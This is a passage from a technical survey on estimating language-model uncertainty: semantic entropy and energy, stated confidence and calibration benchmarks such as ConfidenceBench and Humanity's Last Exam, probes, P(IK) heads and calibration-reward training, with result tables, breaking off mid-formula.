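Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that semantic entropy captures the randomness of generation but not a model's lack of knowledge. They point out that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two candidate tokens, logits of 20 and 10 give the leading token a probability of 0.99995, and so do logits of 12 and 2. In image classifiers, logits tend to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, so their overall level, which the softmax discards, may indicate how familiar an input is.

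Their alternative, semantic energy, groups the samples in the same way but scores each group by the average logit of its tokens. Higher logits mean lower energy and more confidence. They tested it with Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows how often the model was wrong when all its samples agreed. It also gives AUROC over all questions for both methods, and for semantic energy on the questions where the samples agreed. Semantic entropy is 0 on all of those questions, so its AUROC there is always 0.5.

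| Model and questions | Wrong when samples agreed | Entropy, all questions | Energy, all questions | Energy, samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 23% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The first column of figures shows that consistent errors are common, but the general claim that semantic entropy misses lack of knowledge is too broad. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on these factual questions, where many mistakes presumably come from facts that the model never learned or learned badly. It could not rank answers that well if it never detected lack of knowledge. It fails when the model doesn't know a fact but its guesses agree, as with the botanist's nationality.

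The test also doesn't show that semantic energy detects a lack of knowledge. Some of the wrong answers on which the samples agreed are probably misconceptions, which the model may have read many times and may produce with high logits. Ma, Pan and colleagues did not separate these from errors about facts the model had never read. Where the samples agreed, energy ranked answers only modestly better than guessing.

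Semantic energy depends on the absolute level of the logits, which training does not fix. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks. Semantic energy also needs access to the logits, whereas counting groups of answers needs only their text.

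A model's activations can also be checked for signs of uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe might detect this, but it would need training questions, and these might differ from the questions it is later used on.

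### Moving to another subject

Semantic entropy ranks answers about equally well across the subjects researchers have compared. Zhao and colleagues found that its AUROC, averaged over the four models, was between 0.72 and 0.74 on each of the five question sets, including the biomedical one. Individual models differed, however. On school mathematics, for example, AUROC was 0.55 for the smaller Llama and 0.83 for the larger.

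Calibration changes more between the two question sets. When all of Qwen3-8B's samples agreed, the answer was right 75% of the time on TriviaQA and 56% of the time on the Chinese questions. For ERNIE, the figures were 86% and 77%. An operator who used the TriviaQA results to decide how far to trust unanimous answers would have trusted them too much on the Chinese questions. The sets differ in both language and difficulty, so the comparison cannot show which caused the drop in accuracy.

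Small samples add an error that also depends on the subject. Ten answers can have at most ten meanings and usually miss the rare ones, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy from ten answers with a reference value from a hundred. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared error was 0.68 on one set of general-knowledge questions (HotpotQA) and 1.68 on the biomedical set, where a question can have up to 15 reference answers. An entropy threshold chosen on general-knowledge questions could therefore let through too many biomedical answers.

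McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *f* of the *n* answers are the only ones with their meaning, the estimated coverage is

*C* = 1 − *f*/*n*

This is roughly the share of the model's probability that falls on meanings already seen. Ecologists then multiply each group's share by *C* and divide its term in the entropy by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample at all:

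corrected entropy = −Σ *Cp*ᵢ ln(*Cp*ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − *Cp*ᵢ)ⁿ)

In the botanist example, one of the ten answers shares its meaning with no other, so *C* is 0.9 and the correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. A modified version, which also uses the similarity between answers to estimate the number of meanings, reduced the biomedical error for Llama from 1.68 to 0.80. When all ten answers agree, *f* is 0 and the correction changes nothing, so it cannot help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

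Answers also vary when a question has many correct answers. McCabe and colleagues built a test set whose questions have up to 722 correct answers each. A model that knew all 722 would give a different one almost every time, and the entropy of its answers would be as high as if it were guessing.

Karimi and colleagues raise the uncertainty score when the largest group is small or its answers are loosely related, then use labelled questions to choose a cutoff. In their Australian example, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cutoff of 0.58, so the system abstains. The guarantee for this cutoff relies on new questions coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones. So although sampling alone doesn't need calibration data, choosing a cutoff does.

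### Samples, temperature and the judge of equivalence

Ten samples is the usual number. Zhao and colleagues found that sampling more than about five times helped little for short answers, but that paragraphs needed nine or ten samples. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the model's distribution of answers, but they cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time.

Studies disagree about the effect of sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at 0.5 with OPT, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that 1.0 worked better than 0.5 or 2.0 with Llama 3.1. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and saw little sensitivity to the details of sampling. Trying two or three temperatures on the model in use is therefore worthwhile.

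The temperature also changes what a given level of agreement means. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The expected share of samples with the leading answer rises from 0.60 to 0.78, although the model itself is the same. A threshold on agreement is therefore valid only for the temperature at which the operator set it.

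The judge of equivalence can be a small model trained to recognise entailment or a general language model. The small model that Kuhn and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 92.7% of the trivia answers they checked. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 after comparing several judges. Either kind can fail on a specialised subject. If the judge puts two names for the same disease in different groups, the main model will look less certain than it is.

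Semantic entropy can also mislead when correct answers differ in their level of detail. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly asked two models where Einstein was born. One answered "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" or "Germany", all of which are true. The other answered Ulm, Bern or Vienna. Semantic entropy was 1.39 bits for the first model and 1.34 for the second, so the contradictory answers looked slightly more certain. SeSE, which treats a region and a town inside it as related, was lower for the first model, at 1.60 compared with 2.05 for the second.

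Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one answer, or eleven times if the system generates the displayed answer separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did at a temperature of 0.1. Grouping the answers adds between 9 comparisons, when they all agree, and 45, when they all differ, each made in both directions. With a small judge model, these comparisons take little compute relative to generation. For a reasoning model, each sample includes all of its reasoning, so the extra samples can take a lot of compute even when the final answer is one word. Checking a paragraph claim by claim takes one judgement per claim per sample, so 30 claims and ten samples require 300 judgements.

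### Asking more than one model

Repeated sampling changes only the random choices within one model, so it cannot reveal a mistake that the model always makes. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of classifiers, which vary the network itself. Kuhn and colleagues expected ensembles to improve semantic entropy too, but training several large models is usually too expensive. An operator can instead ask existing models from different developers the same question and group all their answers by meaning.

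Suppose model A names Sydney as Australia's capital in ten samples out of ten, while models B and C name Canberra in ten out of ten. The entropy of each model's answers is 0. Pooling the 30 answers gives shares of 0.33 for Sydney and 0.67 for Canberra, and an entropy of 0.64, which reflects the disagreement between the models.

Disagreement between models is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than agreement is of a right one. Developers train their models on overlapping web text, so the models can share misconceptions and give the same wrong answer. Models can also disagree because one is weaker than the others. Before pooling answers, an operator should check each model's accuracy on some questions from the new subject and give less weight to any model that does much worse.

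## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model to state its confidence takes one extra line in the prompt instead of ten samples. It works with any model that returns text, and the stated number is on the same scale as accuracy. The number refers to the meaning of the answer, so different wordings of the same answer don't split the probability.

### The number is generated text

A model that writes "Confidence: 90%" produces the "90" as it produces any other text, by predicting the next token. It does not calculate the number from the token probabilities of its answer or from the share of repeated samples that would agree with it. Training may have created some connection to these measures, but only tests can show how strong it is.

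Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. People also use round numbers to state their confidence, and the researchers suggest that models may be imitating them.

If a model states only a few different confidence values, many answers get the same one. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through school mathematics problems, it answered 93.6% of them correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not help identify the wrong answers.

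### Ways of asking

Two studies from 2023 compared ways of asking models how confident they are. The models tested are now obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest, but later tests still use similar prompts.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on trivia, school science and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-3.5.

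| Source of confidence | Trivia | School science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, then a number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and a guess, then a number in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses, each with a number | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
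| A phrase, converted using a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| A phrase, converted using the model's accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

For the last two rows, the model chose from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of 123 people or how often the model had been right when it used that phrase. The second conversion gave the best results on two of the three sets, but it needs labelled questions from the same set, which an operator new to a subject doesn't have.

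Asking for four guesses also helped. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and a model that lists several guesses has to divide its confidence among them. Most of the gain seems to have come from lower stated confidence rather than better ranking of answers by confidence. On school science, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which depends only on ranking, was 0.744 with one guess and 0.763 with four. Lowering confidence helps only if a model is overconfident, and Claude 1 already had an ECE of 0.049 on trivia, which rose to 0.075 when it was asked for four guesses.

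GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated clearly lower confidence on the misconception questions than on the other two sets. But ECE was still highest on the misconception questions for every method in the table, so confidence did not fall far enough.

Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- a plain request for an answer and a confidence;
- reasoning step by step first;
- judging the answer in a separate chat;
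- stating a confidence for each step, which the researchers then multiplied together;
- giving several guesses.

No prompt worked best in every case. Judging the answer in a separate chat gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.180 over eight question sets, compared with 0.520 for GPT-3. But its mean AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.627, where 0.5 is chance. On professional law questions, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.505. Using five samples separated GPT-3.5's right and wrong answers better than using one stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.730 against 0.564, but on law both were lower, at 0.656 and 0.522.

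The two signals can be combined. One method prompts the model for several ranked guesses in each of five samples, then finds the probabilities that best fit the rankings. This gave GPT-4 a mean ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for agreement alone. Law again had the highest ECE, at 0.153.

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is about a whole task, before or after it makes an attempt. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in which people and four chatbots estimated their scores at both points. People typically lowered their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots did not. On a test of recognising 20 sketches, Gemini predicted about 10 right answers, got fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right.

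### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested newer models on 200 private questions with four options each, which they wrote themselves so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it;
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option;
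- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book;
- unknowable questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

The researchers asked fifteen models every question three times. Each time, they requested an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess. They scored refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse hard questions look better than they are.

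Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than this, and they are in the last five rows of the table. The final column compares each model's Brier score with the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill |
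|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | −0.03 |
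| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

The other six models scored between 0.121 and 0.149. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The random-guess baseline is an odd standard for models that are right more than half the time. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than the baseline. Brier skill is a fairer measure. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the baseline, but its confidence still carried some information. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always stating the same confidence.

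Models were more overconfident on some other questions than on the unknowable ones, even though the unknowable ones are the most unfamiliar. They usually stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, and even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them, though it was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup. A question about a kiosk on a particular day is plainly unanswerable, and the prompt gives the confidence to state for a guess, whereas a question about a famous book looks answerable even if the model cannot recall the exact word.

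### Very hard questions, from 2025 to 2026

The longest public record of stated confidence comes from a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced. Models give an answer and a confidence, and the researchers report a root-mean-square calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure. In the notation used earlier for ECE, it is

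RMS calibration error = √( Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than ECE calculated with the same bins.

In early 2025, the RMS error was above 70% for every model Phan and colleagues tested. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39%. The drop in error alone does not show how much confidence changed. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the RMS error, so the sum of the two is the highest possible mean confidence. The table gives this sum for named models, using figures of 18 February 2026 from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

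| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Highest possible mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Accuracy ranges from 4% to 46%, but the limits on mean confidence in the last column show no trend. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, as the early results suggest, mean confidence is close to these limits. Most of the fall in calibration error would then come from models solving more questions, not from lower confidence on the ones they can't solve. One exception is the second most accurate model on the Scale Labs leaderboard, which was right 46.5% of the time with a calibration error of 20%, so its mean confidence was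 at most 67%.

The organisers' choice of questions also inflates overconfidence, because they rejected questions that leading models could already answer. This is an extreme form of the selection that Juslin and colleagues found in quizzes for people. Some of the official answers were also wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%.

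Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign that a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of 0 if it stated 0% confidence each time.

The same pattern appears on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Chhikara asked six models from 2024 or earlier for an answer and a confidence, first without options and then with four options, one of them correct. Without options, GPT-4o was right 35.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.450, and GPT-4o mini was right 8.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.750. With options, their accuracy rose to 73.4% and 47.4%, and their ECE fell to 0.037 and 0.320. Accuracy plus ECE is between 77% and 84% in all four cases, so mean confidence was probably around 80% in each, although accuracy ranged from 8.5% to 73.4%.

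Models from 2026 still state high confidence in many wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that required them to find evidence. When the evidence was buried, the models stated confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) and below 50 for only 15. These shares don't measure calibration, because they leave out the right answers given with the same confidence.

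### A difficulty scale that models share

A model's stated confidence could reflect what that particular model knows, or only how hard a question looks. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by comparing 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, exam questions in many subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. The models answered only yes or no. On five of the benchmarks, they also asked models that had succeeded with extra context whether they could have succeeded without it.

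Two models can agree about which questions are hard and still say yes at different rates. Suppose A says yes to 80 of 100 questions, B says yes to 40, and all of B's 40 are among A's 80. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41, although both models may rank the questions the same way, with B using a stricter threshold. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which is 1 for A and B. It assumes that each model places questions on a continuous scale of difficulty and has its own threshold for saying yes.

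They then used factor analysis to count how many separate scales the 20 models needed. On general knowledge, a single factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The exam and law questions needed three or four factors, though one was still the strongest. On mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

Models also had different thresholds for saying yes, and those that said yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest. The Gemini models were the most overconfident. Part of a model's stated confidence is therefore a general tendency that would presumably carry over to a new subject.

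The researchers next looked at questions on which one model said yes and another said no, and checked whether the first did better. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over pairs of models, τ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics set. This small effect disappeared among models of similar accuracy, except on the easier mathematics set.

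As a check, they shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence paired with its result, so that two models no longer had the same hard questions. On most benchmarks, τ was then clearly higher than in the real data. This is expected if most of the useful information in confidence is common to all the models, because shared information cancels out when one compares two models on the same question.

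Even the shared scale predicted success poorly on questions that divided the models, meaning those where between 10% and 90% of models were right and between 10% and 90% said yes. On general knowledge, the correlation between the main confidence factor and the main performance factor was 0.23 for these questions, compared with 0.59 for all questions. On law, it was close to 0 for both sets.

In a further test, one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) answered the yes/no question 20 times at a temperature of 1. For each of these models, the table compares how well its share of yes answers and the average of all the models' single answers predicted its success.

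| Benchmark and model | AUROC, own 20 answers | AUROC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Harder mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

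The average of all the models' answers predicted a model's success at least as well as that model's own answers did, apart from a negligible difference on the exam questions. The average beats any one judge partly because it evens out individual quirks, so this table alone doesn't prove that models lack private knowledge of their abilities.

### Limits and contrary evidence

Moran and Whiting collected most of their data as single yes/no answers at a temperature of 0. A model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer yes, so the test could have missed a small amount of self-knowledge. A stated percentage might reveal more, though they chose yes/no answers because models use percentage scales differently. They also removed the source passages from one benchmark and rewrote another, which may have left some questions ambiguous.

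Some evidence suggests that models have private self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting cite work by Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers. But a model that can predict its behaviour may not know whether its answers are right, and fine-tuning may teach an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Mozafari and colleagues found that, for the rarest entities, the larger OLMo model's judgements tracked its training data better than page views did. This also suggests some self-knowledge, though a different model trained on similar web text might have judged just as well.

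Moran and Whiting think confidence follows surface features of a question, such as its length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. These features may be a fair guide to difficulty on a familiar subject, where questions that look hard often are, but they can mislead on an unfamiliar one. A short, plainly worded question about the notice period in a Portuguese lease looks easy, but the answer depends on one article of one statute, and a long question full of Latin terms may have an answer that is in every textbook. The chat models in LifeEval adjusted their confidence too little even when the difficulty was stated in the question, so there is even less reason to expect them to adjust it well when the difficulty is hidden.

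The result also means that, on a new subject, sending each question to the most confident of several models may mostly select the model with the lowest threshold for saying yes. As with pooling answers from several models, it is safer to check each model's accuracy on the subject first.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

Tian and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 for its reasoning didn't noticeably improve its calibration on any of their three question sets. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, asking for reasoning raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. Calibration therefore improved, but stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Both studies predate reasoning models, whose confidence adjusted to question difficulty much better in LifeEval.

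ConfidenceBench allows a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, and the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.006 to 0.016. Some extra reasoning may have helped, but high effort did not improve on standard effort.

Moran and Whiting's results on the easier mathematics set suggest how reasoning helps. This was the only benchmark on which confidence still predicted which of two equally accurate models would solve a problem. The effect came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model (median τ of 0.129), and it was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result.

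Reasoning should therefore make confidence more accurate on unfamiliar questions that a model can work out, such as a new kind of calculation, because a failed attempt is evidence of difficulty. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact. A model can't work out what the Portuguese statute requires by reasoning about how notice periods usually work, and a plausible argument may even make its guess look better founded. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, in which training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer and lead to confident false answers.

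## Training a confidence estimator and using it on another domain

Prompts did little to make stated confidence fall as fast as accuracy, so researchers have also trained models, or small estimators attached to them, on answers already marked right or wrong. These answers usually come from trivia or school mathematics, because software can mark them easily. Contract law is a new subject for an estimator trained on them, even if the main model's training data included a great deal of it.

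### What the estimator predicts

Some confidence estimators predict the probability that a particular answer is right, and others predict the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. If a researcher asks a model ten times where a botanist was born, and six answers name the right town, the first probability is 1 for each of those six answers and 0 for the other four. The second is 0.6 for all ten.

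P(True) is the probability a model gives to the token "true" when it judges whether an answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found it poorly calibrated without examples from the task, with typical values near 0.5. Putting 20 examples in the prompt made it reasonably calibrated but barely improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. The 20 examples came from the same task as the test questions, so getting the best results from P(True) on a new subject requires marked answers from that subject.

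P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it gives any answer.

| Estimator | What it uses | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question and one answer | Whether that answer is right |
| P(IK) | The question | The share of the model's answers that would be right |
| Probe | The model's activations on the question or the answer | Either |
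| Fine-tuned stated confidence | The question, often with the answer | Either, as a number or phrase in the model's text |
| Reinforcement learning | The question, reasoning and answer | Either, through a reward for accurate numbers |

A calibrator can also sit outside the language model, like the random forest that Kamath and colleagues trained to decide when to abstain.

The two kinds of prediction need different scoring. If the model's average accuracy on the botanist question is 0.6 and an estimator predicts 0.6, its Brier score is 0 against that average, but its expected score against single answers is 0.24, because each answer is either right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the gap between the two scores is always the variance of correctness, which for one question is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's accuracy on it. Brier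 scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

### Training on trivia alone

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a value head, a small extra output, to their models. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and put 30 copies of the question into the training data, labelling each copy "know" or "don't know" according to whether that answer was right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training loss on the question is

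−20 ln *p* − 10 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 20/30. The head therefore learns a success rate, although every label is a yes or a no. They trained the whole model along with the head and read the result at the last token of the question.

They then tested the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on other tasks: arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word at the end of a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K. For comparison, they trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. GSM8K was new to both versions. A question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

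| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia ranked questions better than it did on trivia itself, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had trained on arithmetic, so only the ranking transferred. On LAMBADA, neither the ranking nor the scale of the probabilities transferred. The Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because P(IK) was far too low on all the LAMBADA questions.

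Most of the error on new tasks was underconfidence, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues found in image classifiers. This may be because the head had learned what an answerable trivia question looks like, and a passage with a missing word looks different. Underconfidence is less harmful to an operator than overconfidence because it sends right answers to a person instead of letting wrong ones through.

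However, expanding the training set to four tasks changed the head from underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K, even though its AUROC and Brier score there both improved. This may be because many of the arithmetic training questions are as simple as 4 plus 9, so the head learned to assign high confidence to numerical answers, including answers to word problems that need several steps. An operator therefore could not have assumed that the head would be underconfident on a new task.

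P(IK) did respond to information that the training questions never contained. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. It also rose when the prompt included hints to GSM8K problems, although misleading hints raised it to some extent too.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is. They trained heads on two models of equal size with different pretraining data, then compared the models' P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. These differences of about 6 percentage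 points are real but small, which fits Moran and Whiting's later finding that models mostly share one scale of difficulty.

### Teaching a model to state a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans made the first well-known attempt to train a model to state its confidence in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on multiplication and division and on problems with several right answers. The model was moderately calibrated on these new types of problem. But all the problems in their test, CalibratedMath, were arithmetic, where the length of the numbers predicts much of the difficulty.

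In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned open models on answers to general questions, marked correct or incorrect, from a mix of datasets. They tested the models on MMLU, which was not in the mix. About a thousand marked answers were enough to beat methods that only prompt the model. Training a small classifier on frozen activations was less effective than training that also changed the model's own features.

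### Probes on other datasets

Probes on frozen activations remain attractive because they take very little compute to run. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one dataset generally failed on others, and concluded that models represent correctness in several task-specific ways rather than through one universal signal.

Yang and colleagues ran the most complete cross-domain test. They trained linear probes on three open models and seven datasets to predict a model's accuracy on a question before it answers. They labeled each question with the model's average accuracy over 100 sampled answers, though ten samples gave nearly the same result in a separate check. The table gives Brier scores against these labels for Olmo-3-7B on five of the datasets. The last row is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's average accuracy on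 the dataset. Predicting *a* for every question would score no higher than this, so a probe that scores above it does worse than a constant prediction.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
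| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Constant, at most | 0.250 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.210 |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, which both contain mathematics problems, but poorly between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which both contain short factual questions. Olmo answers 93% of GSM8K and 90% of MATH correctly, but 49% of TriviaQA and 2% of SimpleQA. For transfer, similar accuracy on the two datasets seems to matter at least as much as similar subject matter. The probe trained on MMLU, where accuracy is 70%, also did well on mathematics problems.

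A probe carries over the success rate of its training questions, which produces a hard-easy effect: it is overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones. The probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.604 on SimpleQA, where nearly every answer is wrong, so its typical confidence there must have been around 0.78, the square root of that score. The probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.138 on GSM8K, and since few of those answers are wrong, at least half of that error must be underconfidence.

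Trained probes can do worse than asking the model how confident it is. On SimpleQA, the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b scored 0.189 without any training (lower is better). Of six probes trained on the same model with other datasets, only the one trained on TriviaQA did better, scoring 0.089. The probe trained on MMLU scored 0.273, and the one trained on GSM8K scored 0.863.

Probes get low Brier scores on SimpleQA by predicting that the model will almost always fail, so a low score there is little evidence that a probe can tell which questions the model will answer correctly. Even for probes trained on SimpleQA, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.16, compared with about 0.64 for probes trained and tested on TriviaQA. This is partly because nearly all the SimpleQA accuracies are 0, which leaves little to rank.

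### Reinforcement learning with a Brier-type reward

A reasoning model can also learn to state better numbers through trial and error. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a second reward to the usual one for a right answer:

reward = *c* + 1 − (*p* − *c*)²,

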